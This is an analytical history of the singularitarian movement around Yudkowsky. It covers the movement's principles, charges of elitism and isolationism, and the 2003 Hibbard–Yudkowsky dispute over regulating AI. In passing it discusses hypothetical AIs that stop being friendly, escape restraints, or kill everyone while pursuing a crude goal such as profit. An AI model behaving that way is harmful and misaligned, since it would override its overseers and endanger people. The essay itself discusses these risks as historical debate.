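# Elitism, isolationism and cooperation in the singularitarian movement

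## Who the singularitarians were and what their critics charged

Singularitarians were activists who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's and the changes that would follow. They expected it within decades and hoped it would free everyone from poverty, disease and death. The movement took shape on internet mailing lists around 2000. Its central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence who was twenty at the start of that year. The movement was small, but larger communities concerned with the dangers of AI partly grew out of it. A lasting complaint was that singularitarians thought only they were fit to handle humanity's future and kept apart from everyone else who was trying to protect it.

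"Singularity" in this sense comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who argued that nobody can extrapolate past the arrival of minds greater than our own. Such minds were usually expected to arise through self-improvement. Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated guide from the movement's early years, described an AI that learns to design computer processors and produces one twice as fast as its own. Running on the new processor, it completes the next doubling in half the time, and so on. If the first doubling took a year, the endless series would finish within two years, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The calculation ignores factories, materials and design problems that get harder, but it helps explain why many singularitarians expected a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise of one AI system to superhuman ability. Worley reported that the boldest forecasts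 put this between 2005 and 2010 and the more cautious ones as late as 2030.

Much of the later dispute follows from this view. If one system could surpass everyone else within months, its builders would in effect decide the future for the rest of humanity, and most other projects for improving the world would look slow or irrelevant.

### The history of the word

According to the Extropy Institute's *Lexicon of Terms* (2003), the extropian Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. Extropians were the early, largely libertarian wing of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits, and they liked inventing words. This one did not catch on at once. It still had no entry when Max More (2001), the institute's president, revised an earlier version of the lexicon almost ten years after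 the lexicon first appeared, though he mentioned it among the obvious words to add.

By then Yudkowsky had taken over the word. He says, in an account reproduced on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), that Plus "didn't do much with it" and gave him ownership of it when he decided to build a movement and asked. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a mailing list for people who wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky (2000) then formally redefined the word in a manifesto, *The Singularitarian Principles*. "Singularity" now meant the event instead of the idea, and "-arian" meant an active advocate instead of a believer, so a singularitarian was "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He treated activism as a matter of degree, scoring occasional help at 25 per cent and full-scale planning at 80, and conceded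 that some members' activism might so far consist of waiting for something to do.

His prominence drew teasing. In September 2000, after a member asked for a vote on whether "Singularians" would be a better name, a correspondent proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*, answered "This is not a cult" and denied that he had authority over any other singularitarian or any other living thing.

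Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used the word "singularitarian" much more loosely. In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, which the Kurzweil Library hosts as *The Six Epochs* (2005), he applied it to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. He also defined the Singularity more broadly, as a period of technological change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. Time noted that the book was a best seller, so most outsiders probably met this meaning first.

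In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) had already argued that Kurzweil's outlook left no room for activism. Kurzweil wanted to show that the Singularity was coming regardless, so the suggestion that some action would improve its chances sounded to him like an admission that it might fail. Yudkowsky wrote that Kurzweil had an idea, whereas his own side were "people with a cause". Despite this disagreement, the two men and the investor Peter Thiel started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006.

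Outsiders kept confusing the two senses. The science journalist John Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he had spoiled a 2008 interview by mistaking Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. By early 2013, LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* entry listed several meanings, including anyone who merely predicts a Singularity, and mentioned Yudkowsky's suggestion, perhaps a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". In 2014, few people were willing to call themselves singularitarians, according to Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+*.

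Cannon (2016), in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, rejected the label partly because he associated it with fatalism, which Yudkowsky had also criticized in Kurzweil. The activists had given him some grounds for this, since Worley's guide described the Singularity as inevitable and treated its safety as the part that people could influence. The futurist David Wood, by contrast, puts the word on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he uses it for the views that artificial general intelligence (AI with a human's common sense and general knowledge) could arrive within a few decades, would be very hard to control, and might turn out very badly or very well.

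Critics of "singularitarians" may therefore mean quite different people. A complaint about refusing to cooperate makes sense only against people who were trying to do something, which suggests that it was aimed at the activists.

### The organisations

The activists worked in, or argued with, a handful of small organisations:

- The Extropy Institute, under More, was the extropians' main organisation from the early 1990s until it closed in 2006. Yudkowsky described the extropians' mailing list as the parent of his own.
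- The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in 1998 as a more academic and politically mixed body. It took the name Humanity+ in 2009.
- SL4 was the mailing list on which singularitarians debated in the 2000s. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on a scale of comfort with radical future technology.
- The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was the movement's own nonprofit. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, had proposed an institution of this kind, and it came into being in July 2000. Its main concern became "Friendly AI", a superhuman AI that would act reliably for humanity's good.
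- Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes set up the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in the mid-2000s. It became a home for technoprogressives, left-wing transhumanists who want governments to regulate new technology for safety and spread its benefits.
- LessWrong is a website for essays and discussion about reasoning well, which Yudkowsky launched in 2009.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the name that the Singularity Institute adopted in 2013.

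People moved between these groups, and Bostrom helped to found two of them. Anyone who accuses singularitarians of isolation therefore has to say whom they were isolated from. Cooperation between two transhumanist bodies that share members is weak evidence of openness, and work with a university department, a government or a campaign that had no ties to transhumanism would be much better evidence.

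### Four claims and how to test them

Critics have accused singularitarians of elitism and isolationism, and each charge contains two separate claims. The charge of elitism is that singularitarians thought only they were competent to decide humanity's future, and that they expected only an elite to benefit from it. The charge of isolationism is that they dismissed politics and reform movements, and that they would not work with other groups. Any of these four claims could be true while the others are false.

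To support the claim about competence, a critic would have to find singularitarians arguing that the public, governments or outside scientists should have no say, or planning to launch a superhuman AI without consulting those groups. Evidence that singularitarians let outsiders make decisions, or changed plans because outsiders objected, would count against the claim. Worley wrote that singularitarians were looking for people who could help them achieve the Singularity, and were not interested in spreading their ideas to everyone. This shows that they thought the work needed unusual ability, but not that they thought outsiders should have no say in it. A patient can believe that surgery needs unusual ability and still expect to decide whether to have the operation. Yudkowsky's denials of authority do not settle the point either, because a person who builds a superhuman AI can decide a great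 deal for others without giving anyone an order.

The suspicion that only an elite would benefit is older than the organised movement. The Extropy Institute's lexicon includes a joke term, which it credits to Dale Carrico in 1996, for the "mistaken idea" that powerful technologies would decimate non-transhumanists during the Singularity and that some transhumanists would welcome this. Predicting that the rich will gain first is not proof of elitism, since someone may predict this and deplore it. Approving of that outcome would be stronger evidence, as would a plan to reserve the gains for members, funders or early adopters. The commitment in the *Principles* to a Singularity for all of humanity is evidence against the charge, but it would be stronger evidence if singularitarians had also worked out how an AI could deliver on it.

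Hughes was among the critics who charged that singularitarians dismissed ordinary politics. Singularitarians did have a reason to give it low priority. Worley explained that they worked only on technologies leading to the Singularity, and expected other advances either to become moot afterwards or to develop rapidly then. The same reasoning could easily extend to elections or poverty relief. But giving a cause low priority is different from dismissing it, because any small group has to leave most of the world's problems to others. Supporting the charge would require evidence that singularitarians called reform futile or harmful, or actively opposed it. Policy proposals, support for regulation or practical help to reformers would be evidence against it.

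The clearest evidence that singularitarians refused to work with others would be an invitation they turned down, or secrecy that made joint work impossible. Jointly run conferences, co-written papers and shared funding would be evidence of cooperation. A shortage of joint projects proves little, because universities and other movements may have avoided a group with few staff and strange-sounding aims.

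### Principles, attitudes and conduct

On each of these claims, what singularitarians professed, what they privately felt and what their organisations did may differ. Yudkowsky's charter for the 1999 mailing list is an example. In principle he claimed no right to decide who was a singularitarian, "only the job of guessing". He was less modest in his attitude to newcomers, worrying that "enthusiastic idiots" would drive the serious members away. In practice he approved each subscriber himself, asked members to treat posts as semi-confidential, and barred debate about whether a given future was desirable, referring it to the extropians' list. Yet he wanted internet entrepreneurs, science-fiction authors and AI researchers to join even if the Singularity interested them only slightly, and he would relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire". The rules were selective, and in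 that sense elitist, but they were hardly those of a group that wanted nothing to do with outsiders.

Stated principles are the easiest evidence to find and to produce. Yudkowsky also warned in the *Principles* that he had no particular authority to define them and that a singularitarian could renounce most of them. Attitudes are harder to establish. Public mailing-list archives preserve many unguarded remarks, but they over-represent the people who posted most, and one angry message is poor evidence of what a whole movement thought. Conduct deserves the most weight because it requires people to give up money, time or control, although the same act can have several motives. For example, a group may keep its membership small out of contempt for outsiders or because it has no one to handle correspondence.

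Yudkowsky later declared everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. The early texts are still good evidence of what he believed when he wrote them, but a critic who uses them against the Singularity Institute of 2010 has to show that the belief was still held then.

### The movement's descendants

The movement's most direct successor is MIRI, which identifies itself as the former Singularity Institute in a note to its edition of Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Another successor is the rationalist community, the people who gathered around LessWrong to study and practise better reasoning. Yudkowsky's collected essays, which MIRI published in 2015 according to his *About this Site* (2015), are among the community's founding texts.

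Effective altruism and AI safety came only partly from the singularitarian movement. Effective altruism, which uses evidence and argument to find the best ways of helping others, took some of its concern with AI from the singularitarians, but it also grew out of work on global poverty by Oxford philosophers and charity evaluators. AI safety, the research field mainly associated with severe risks from advanced systems, got early ideas and some of its first funders from the singularitarians, and much of the rest from university computer scientists and AI companies.

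Findings about these successors therefore do not automatically apply to the singularitarians. Most people now in AI safety arrived after the label had fallen out of favour, and many would reject the 1999 list's aim of reaching the Singularity as fast as possible. If a survey found that AI safety researchers in the 2020s came from a narrow set of backgrounds, that would be evidence about a field with many origins. To trace the narrowness back to the movement, a critic would need to show that the same people or the same organisation had kept up a particular habit, for instance in how they recruited. Such continuity is most likely to be found at MIRI, since Yudkowsky stayed there throughout. The same restriction applies to defenders, since a broad coalition around MIRI in 2025 does not show that the Singularity Institute was open to allies in 2003.

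## What the Singularitarian Principles said about outsiders and rivals

*The Singularitarian Principles*, in the version that Yudkowsky dated 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001, is the fullest statement of what the early singularitarians said they believed. It has four definitional principles, which anyone who wanted to be called a singularitarian had to accept, and five descriptive ones, which Yudkowsky expected most singularitarians to share but left them free to reject. The promise that everyone would share in the Singularity was definitional, but the opposition to restricting technology was only descriptive, so in theory a singularitarian could favour regulation.

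### Who should benefit

Yudkowsky used "Globalism" to name the rule that a private Singularity does not count. He imagined someone who wants to be the first person to copy her mind into a computer, and who expects whoever is first to take everything and exclude everyone else. She is trying to bring about a Singularity, but Yudkowsky would not call her a singularitarian. He compared the word with "libertarian", since a person who wants liberty only for himself could just as well support a dictatorship. He made the rule strict because he feared that people with uglier aims would take over the idea, and that critics would then be right to call its followers Nazis.

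The rule allowed selfish motives and pessimism. A member could be "in it for the godhood" if he believed that godhood was open to everyone, and could expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity if he accepted that he would die too. Yudkowsky thought that any technology so powerful would affect all humans in exactly the same way, because the differences between them would be too small to matter. This prediction is doubtful, since engineers might build a very powerful machine to obey one owner. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and that the first group to develop AI might win control of everything. In that case, a singularitarian had to be willing to let a fellow singularitarian develop it first.

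A group can also share humanity's fate and still decide it without giving everyone else a say.

Apotheosis was the best outcome, in which every human being would live forever and grow endlessly in mind and character. Yudkowsky wrote that he could look any abused child or starving beggar in the eye because he was working to end their suffering permanently. This is good evidence against the charge that singularitarians wanted the benefits for an elite, though he said little about how the benefits would reach everyone, beyond hoping that a Friendly AI would respect each person's choices. He also refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against "the ultimate good", and thought that if superintelligent machines saw no reason to keep humans alive, they might be right.

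Under the heading of Solidarity, Yudkowsky argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He reasoned that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would also leave many people then alive to die of old age, and he wanted his four grandparents to live. He put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. But with a world population of roughly six billion, a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 60 million lives on average, more than would be lost by waiting. The case for haste therefore depends on the belief that delay would not make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky believed delay would make it more dangerous, because enforcing a delay would take coercion, which would push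 the work into secret laboratories run by rogue states or terrorists.

Yudkowsky wrote that even if a superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, creating it "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", since dying to bring about something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He did not suggest asking people whether they agreed. This passage supports the charge that singularitarians thought themselves competent to decide for others more than anything else in the *Principles* does. He did write that the Singularity belonged to humanity, and that even "technopagans", people who mixed technology with magic, had a right to help with it, though that did not give them a right to object to it.

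### A movement without leaders

Independence meant that each singularitarian treated the Singularity as a personal goal and did not need encouragement or permission to pursue it. If all the others died in a trucking accident, the last one would carry on. In Yudkowsky's view, not even Vinge or the Singularity Institute had authority over members, except what members gave them.

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with an example in which Alice gives Bob a million dollars for a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Ordinarily Bob would owe Alice gratitude, and Carol would owe Bob obedience. Yudkowsky argued that singularitarians would owe each other neither, because all three are using one another to reach an end that each of them wants. He called this egalitarian, but warned that the principle might reflect his personal philosophy more than the other principles did and that it had yet to prove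 itself in practice.

Independence is a fair answer to the suspicion that the movement was a cult, but it also made agreements with outsiders harder. A government that wanted singularitarians to halt a dangerous project would have had nobody to negotiate with, since no member could promise that the others would stop.

### The case against suppressing rival technologies

Among rivals, Yudkowsky worried most about other technologists. He expected molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to lead inevitably to a short global war, and he wanted AI to arrive first. He asked why he did not simplify his life by trying to delay nanotechnology, and answered with the principle of Nonsuppression, for which he gave four arguments.

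One pragmatic argument in the Singularitarian Principles was that if the Western democracies slowed or banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead, just as refusing to build nuclear weapons might have handed victory to Hitler or later to Stalin. The Principles did support efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed. Those efforts need governments with a good deal of power, so the Principles did not oppose all state control. The example concerned a ban in only some countries, so it doesn't show whether a worldwide ban would fail in the same way.

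He also argued that fear of technology spreads. Persuading Congress to regulate nanotechnology, he said, would make it easier to regulate AI, and a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would soon grow into a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". He compared this to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. The political forecast is plausible, but it is a reason to oppose nanotechnology regulation only for people who already think regulating AI would be bad.

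The ethical argument was more modest. Yudkowsky argued that human beings have evolved emotions and cannot trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards, so he could not presume to know better than the transhumanists developing "dangerous" technologies. He added that nanotechnology might even be needed to build the hardware that AI would run on. This modesty counts against the idea that he thought only he was competent. Yet he deferred to the developers and not to the people who feared them, and the same modesty would have been a reason to go slowly with AI.

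The last argument was that transhumanists were caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking but both are worse off if both attack. Yudkowsky supposed that for every person who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably another who felt the reverse. He gave no numbers, so the payoffs in this table are only illustrative. Each group starts with 3 points, gains 1 if it hinders the technology it fears, and loses 3 if the other group hinders the technology it favors. The AI group's score comes first.

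| | Nanotechnology group holds back | Nanotechnology group campaigns against AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI group holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **AI group campaigns against nanotechnology** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The AI group and the nanotechnology group each score one point more by campaigning, whatever the other does. A group that campaigns gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other does not campaign, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. But if both campaign, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would have had if neither did. Yudkowsky thought that such a quarrel would leave the future to less far-sighted organisations while the transhumanists sabotaged each other.

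In a single round of the dilemma, neither group has a reason to hold back. A truce depends on the threat of reprisal, which Yudkowsky made by calling any project that deliberately moved against you "fair game for direct opposition". Suppose that after one breach both groups campaign against each other for good. The group that broke the truce gets 4 points once and then 1 point a round, instead of 3 points every round. With these numbers, a group can expect to score at least as well by keeping the truce as long as the chance of a further round is always at least one in three. A hard takeoff makes that condition difficult to meet, because a group that believes it is about to build a superintelligence has little reason to fear what its rivals might do next year.

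The truce also assumes that each group would lose more from a ban on its own technology than it would gain from a ban on the other. That is doubtful if each group thinks the other's technology will kill everyone. If the gain from hindering the rival rises from 1 point to 5, two successful campaigns leave each group with 3 + 5 − 3 = 5 points, more than the 3 they get from mutual restraint. Both would then prefer to see both technologies banned, and there would be no dilemma. Yudkowsky could reply that bans do not work, which makes the gain small, and that AI was humanity's protection against nanotechnology, which makes the loss of it very large. But then his case rests mostly on his pragmatic argument and his confidence in AI, and the prisoner's dilemma adds little for anyone who doubts them.

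### People outside the truce

The game includes only the two groups of technologists, although everyone else's lives are at stake. If each group is right about the other's technology, both technologies are deadly and the public would do best if both were banned. A truce between the groups would then be like two factories agreeing not to report each other's pollution. Regulators have no technology of their own to protect, so they have nothing to trade for a place in the agreement.

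Yudkowsky wrote that "Luddites", his word for opponents of technology, were the one group that transhumanists of every kind despised. He blamed them for interminable regulations, panic in the media and illegal sabotage, and wrote that if they had ever accomplished anything, "we don't know about it". If they had got their way, he wrote, cars would have been suppressed to protect jobs in the saddle industry and penicillin would still be in trials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Part of this is obviously a joke, but he puts legislators and safety officials in the same category as saboteurs and does not allow that a regulator might be right about a particular danger.

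The *Principles* hold that everyone should benefit from the Singularity, but they oppose public control of the means of reaching it. Yudkowsky saw no contradiction because he thought public control was one of the main things that could prevent those benefits.

Yudkowsky's hostility was older than his interest in superintelligence. He recalled in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) that the remark about the saddle industry was his father's. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources, and he grew up seeing history as a long fight between scientists and people who opposed vaccination and steam engines. He especially scorned those who took a middle position and set up solemn committees to display their caution, and anyone who said that technology had risks as well as benefits sounded to him like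 one of them. He had written in the *Principles* that an intellectual heritage is not an argument, but his own heritage probably helped make these arguments seem stronger than they were.

### The Shock Level scale

Yudkowsky placed the Luddites at "Shock Level Negative Two" on a scale he devised in 1999. The scale runs from level 0, for people comfortable with the technology of the day, to level 4, for those comfortable with the idea of minds far beyond human ones. It was supposed to measure how calmly people could consider such ideas. In October 2000 Yudkowsky explained that someone at level 2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair", and that most people were misusing the scale to describe what fascinated them. He put followers of New Age spirituality at about minus 3, because pyramids could still impress them.

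The scale was a sensible reminder to enthusiasts that a listener who has never heard of nanotechnology will not take in a lecture on superintelligence. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology, recommended it for "memetic engineering", or designing ideas so that they spread, in a notice titled *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*. According to the notice, readers had probably found their own level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones flaky. The institute said it did not endorse any level as correct, but it explained how careful wording could move people up the scale.

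Many users considered higher shock levels more correct, as a blogger on LessWrong observed in *Shock levels are point estimates*. He also observed that careful thinking tended to raise a person's level, and he found this suspicious. Nobody should be able to predict which way a rational estimate will move next, yet shock levels mostly went up.

He attributed this to people picturing one most likely future when they should picture many. Suppose an ignorant futurist gives each of four inventions a 20 per cent chance: molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. A better-informed futurist gives them 70, 8, 1 and 1 per cent. Both expect 0.8 inventions on average (4 × 0.2 and 0.7 + 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01). But if each predicts only what is more likely than not, the ignorant one predicts no inventions and the informed one predicts molecular manufacturing. They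 then seem to be at different shock levels, although they expect the same amount of change. The blogger made an exception for level 4, which depends on a single technology, superhuman intelligence, rather than on a total of several.

A self-described former singularitarian replied with a different objection, that people at the higher levels consider those levels more correct, but people at the lower levels could say the same of their own. A scale of composure could therefore encourage insularity. A member who ranks a critic at level 1 can attribute the criticism to shock and not answer it, and a critic who learns to talk calmly about superintelligence appears to have made progress whether or not the objection was sound. Yudkowsky later warned against a cruder form of this mistake in *Eutopia is Scary*, where he called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs.

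In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described the SL4 mailing list as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, that preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. Newcomers could try the chat room, which SL4 advertised as "sometimes newbie-friendly". Specialists of every kind have forums like this, most of them harmless, but the approach was a problem for SL4 because a newcomer's basic question might be whether anyone should build a superintelligence at all.

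Yudkowsky had been similarly selective with the earlier 1999 list, but he gave a practical reason. He turned away people who were merely curious because members would share fewer unpublished ideas in front of them, and proposed posting a weekly summary on the extropians' list instead (*Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky, 1999). Asked whether his own list was only for rich people, he replied that it was also for volunteers, students, writers and researchers.

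### What Yudkowsky took back

Besides calling his early work obsolete, Yudkowsky asks visitors to his personal website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This request covers the *Principles* but does not identify their mistakes. He was more specific about two of them in later essays.

Yudkowsky gave up the belief that a superintelligence would be moral by nature. In an email exchange with Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1998) had argued that if something was the moral thing to do, the beings that came after the Singularity would be bound by the same reasoning. Bostrom replied that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and that he did not see why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. By 2001 Yudkowsky was hedging, writing in the *Principles* that superintelligent "probably" meant super-ethical, but that he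 did not know whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* sets out the reasoning behind the old belief and rejects it. He had argued that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can't affect a decision and people should act as if life has a meaning. Since humans had failed to discover that meaning, he thought they should build a superintelligence to find it. He took anyone who objected that it would wipe out humanity to be claiming either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was. He later saw that he had never properly defined "intelligence" or "meaning", and had assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel compelled to do it. Without that assumption, a machine might kill everyone for no good reason, and there is no reason to want a Singularity that exterminates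 humanity.

Yudkowsky also gave up going as fast as possible. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated the change to late 2002, when he looked again at his 1997 AI designs and realised what they would have done if anyone had built them. He decided that he had to stop and admit that he was not ready. He wished he had followed the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Running the best project available would not protect him, because nature could still kill him. *Raised in Technophilia* also makes the survival argument for haste look weaker. In it, Yudkowsky admitted that he had been planning to rush ahead with AI before he noticed the danger of nanotechnology, which then became his new reason for the same plan.

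This affected Yudkowsky's view of rivals. In the *Principles* he had described singularitarians as united by the fact that "your success counts as my success". That is hard to maintain once another group's success might kill everyone. Replying to the 2008 essay, the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that a small group that insisted on solving the safety problem first was unlikely to finish first, and so unlikely to affect the future. Yudkowsky, who had stopped racing but still intended to build the machine, answered that his competitors wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had worked out, and that nobody could see the problem clearly without putting rivals and time pressure out of mind.

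*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career and had not obviously learned from his mistakes. The post was about how far to trust his risk estimates, not whether he was an elitist, but its criticism is relevant here because the case for letting a small group act on everyone's behalf depends heavily on that group's judgement.

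Nonsuppression lasted longest, and singularitarians were still arguing about regulation in 2003, after Yudkowsky had stopped favoring speed. In 2008 he still thought his childhood self had been roughly right about who the "Bad Guys" were, although he now stressed that they were ordinary people with a different view of the world. He cited an estimate that the FDA's slow approvals prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000 to 120,000. A reader pointed out that the estimate leaves out everyone the agency protects by deterring quacks from selling worthless medicines. Another objected that evidence about medicines cannot settle how to regulate technology in general. The second objection is more serious, because a bad drug does not threaten the whole species.

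By 2016 Yudkowsky's doubts were mainly practical. He told Horgan in the Scientific American interview that he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers. He would have liked a well-paid research project on an island, whose members could work on parts of the problem without publishing results that brought the danger closer, but he saw almost no hope of that. MIRI later reversed the principle altogether by supporting a ban on superintelligence.

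## The argument with Bill Hibbard over regulation and democratic politics, 2003–2006

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, agreed with the singularitarians that machines would one day far exceed human intelligence, and had written a book about making them safe. But he and the singularitarians disagreed about who should be in charge. On 9 May 2003 he posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to SL4 and a second mailing list, arguing that the Singularity Institute had failed to see the importance of politics (Hibbard, 2003).

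Hibbard expected individual researchers, many of them well-meaning, to make the breakthroughs in AI, but he did not expect them to stay in control. They would publish their ideas, sell them or work for hire, or a government might seize the work, as he said had happened with encryption research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", and a researcher's desktop machine would not be able to compete. A corporation would give its AI the goal of making profits, and a government would want political and military power. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments and an agency that monitored AI development, could force such organisations to protect everyone's interests. He had in mind rules like those that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers.

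He also complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" undefined, so a company could define them to suit itself and still claim to follow the guidelines.

### The case against a law

Hibbard was attacking section 4.2.1 of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the institute's book-length plan for a safe AI. He quoted Yudkowsky's claim that AI would tend to be safe because "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who were most likely to solve the problem. Hibbard also quoted Yudkowsky's statement that he "would expect the final set of regulations adopted to be completely unworkable" if someone asked Congress to enforce a set of rules.

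Yudkowsky gave reasons for these sentences, which by themselves sound like a request to trust clever people. He thought a committee would enforce whatever seemed most plausible to its members. Every proposal he had heard would have required some supposedly unbreakable restraint, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have to obey. He believed that no restraint would hold an AI once it stopped wanting to be friendly.

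He also doubted that inspectors could check what mattered. He thought they could find out whether a nanotechnology device encrypted its own blueprint, but not whether an AI's programmers had been honest with themselves about why they taught it what they did. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, built from separate, self-contained parts. A programmer who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

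Yudkowsky conceded that a review board that understood less than the average researcher could still do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He doubted that this would make up for the chaos the board would cause in all the other projects. But the condition is easier to meet than he implied. If each of ten leading projects has an independent 5 per cent chance of being less competent than the board, the chance that at least one of them is less competent is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Yudkowsky believed that one incompetent project could kill everyone, so the weakest serious competitor matters a great deal. He answered that the smartest researchers would be ahead of the weak projects anyway.

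Yudkowsky did not want Congress to enact his own theory either. He wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a social process, and stops working as soon as someone else makes the same demand. His position was hardly a bid for power, but it left the decisions to whoever was building AI.

### Accident or conflict of interest

Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard within a day. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. People who fought over an AI's values, he argued, were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He expected an AI told to maximise profits to destroy its owner along with everybody else, rather than make the owner ruler of the world, because anyone who chose so crude a goal would not understand AI well enough to make it do what they meant.

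He thought that people who did understand the problem would have nothing to fight over. If they knew how to give an AI any values at all, they could give it values that fairly represented all of humanity and could improve as human morality improved. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had imagined a superintelligence offering each of the world's six billion people an equal share of the Solar System, because it would not care how much money anyone had. He found it hard to believe that anyone who could build such a mind would use it for something "so small and mean" as personal gain.

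The claim that a selfish owner would fail is an engineering claim, and a strong one if making AI safe is very difficult. The claim that capable people would be generous is much weaker. Hibbard argued that the researchers' employers would choose the goals, and an employer can overrule or replace a generous researcher. Yudkowsky answered that the institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale at any price, but this did not show how Microsoft would behave. Hibbard's forecast about ownership has held up well, since large companies now own the most capable AI systems and run them in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

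Yudkowsky could imagine rules simple enough to keep people safe even if they did not understand intelligence, but he could not write them. He thought his guidelines would protect a project only if its researchers already understood enough to have written them themselves. He attributed Hibbard's disagreement to six assumptions about AI, all of which Yudkowsky rejected. Hibbard answered them one by one on 11 May.

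| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He had never said "short-term". Intelligence involves understanding long-term effects. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same kind of AI. | Power depends on algorithms too, but powerful organisations will get hold of the essential ones. |
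| No AI improves itself rapidly or comes "first"; everyone's AI improves at about the same rate. | "Where did this come from?" His book discussed how AIs would evolve. |
| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | It will not be simple, but people expect governments to do this for nuclear power. |
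| Developers' interests conflict with society's in ways that officials can understand, and resolving the conflict is worth more than the developers' greater competence. | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

Much of this was misunderstanding, but Hibbard and Yudkowsky still disagreed about whether inspectors could judge a design and whether there was a conflict of interest worth inspecting for. Yudkowsky weighed what society would gain by restraining selfish developers against what it would lose by giving decisions to less competent people. He put the gain close to zero because he thought a selfish AI would almost never work as its owner intended. He conceded that some programs could have large social effects without being able to rapidly improve themselves, but these were "not the kind of AI I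 worry about", and he was willing to treat disputes over them as ordinary politics.

### The demand for one enforceable rule

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe Singularity more likely if the government tried to enforce it. He said this challenge had "so far defeated every single proponent of AI regulation".

The institute had already expressed doubts on this point in October 2000, when its director, Brian Atkins, asked whether the government was going to watch every line of code that every hacker on the planet typed. The complaint was also fair to advocates of regulation in general. The Alignment Forum's later entry *regulation and ai risk* described several of them as "vague on the details".

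Hibbard answered three days later, warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine his ideas. His draft required any machine that could learn and could perform at least *N* mathematical operations a second to start with human happiness as its only "reinforcement value", the thing it learns to increase. A separate program, trained by experts in human behaviour, would recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. He guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵, 25 times the speed of the computing centre he gave as an example of where AI might first appear.

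He described a strict and a looser way to enforce this. In the strict version, only the government could build such machines, in something like the Manhattan Project, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee design reviews. In the looser version, private projects could get licences, but inspectors would work inside their design teams and the designers would have to prove that they were complying. Treaties would set up an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

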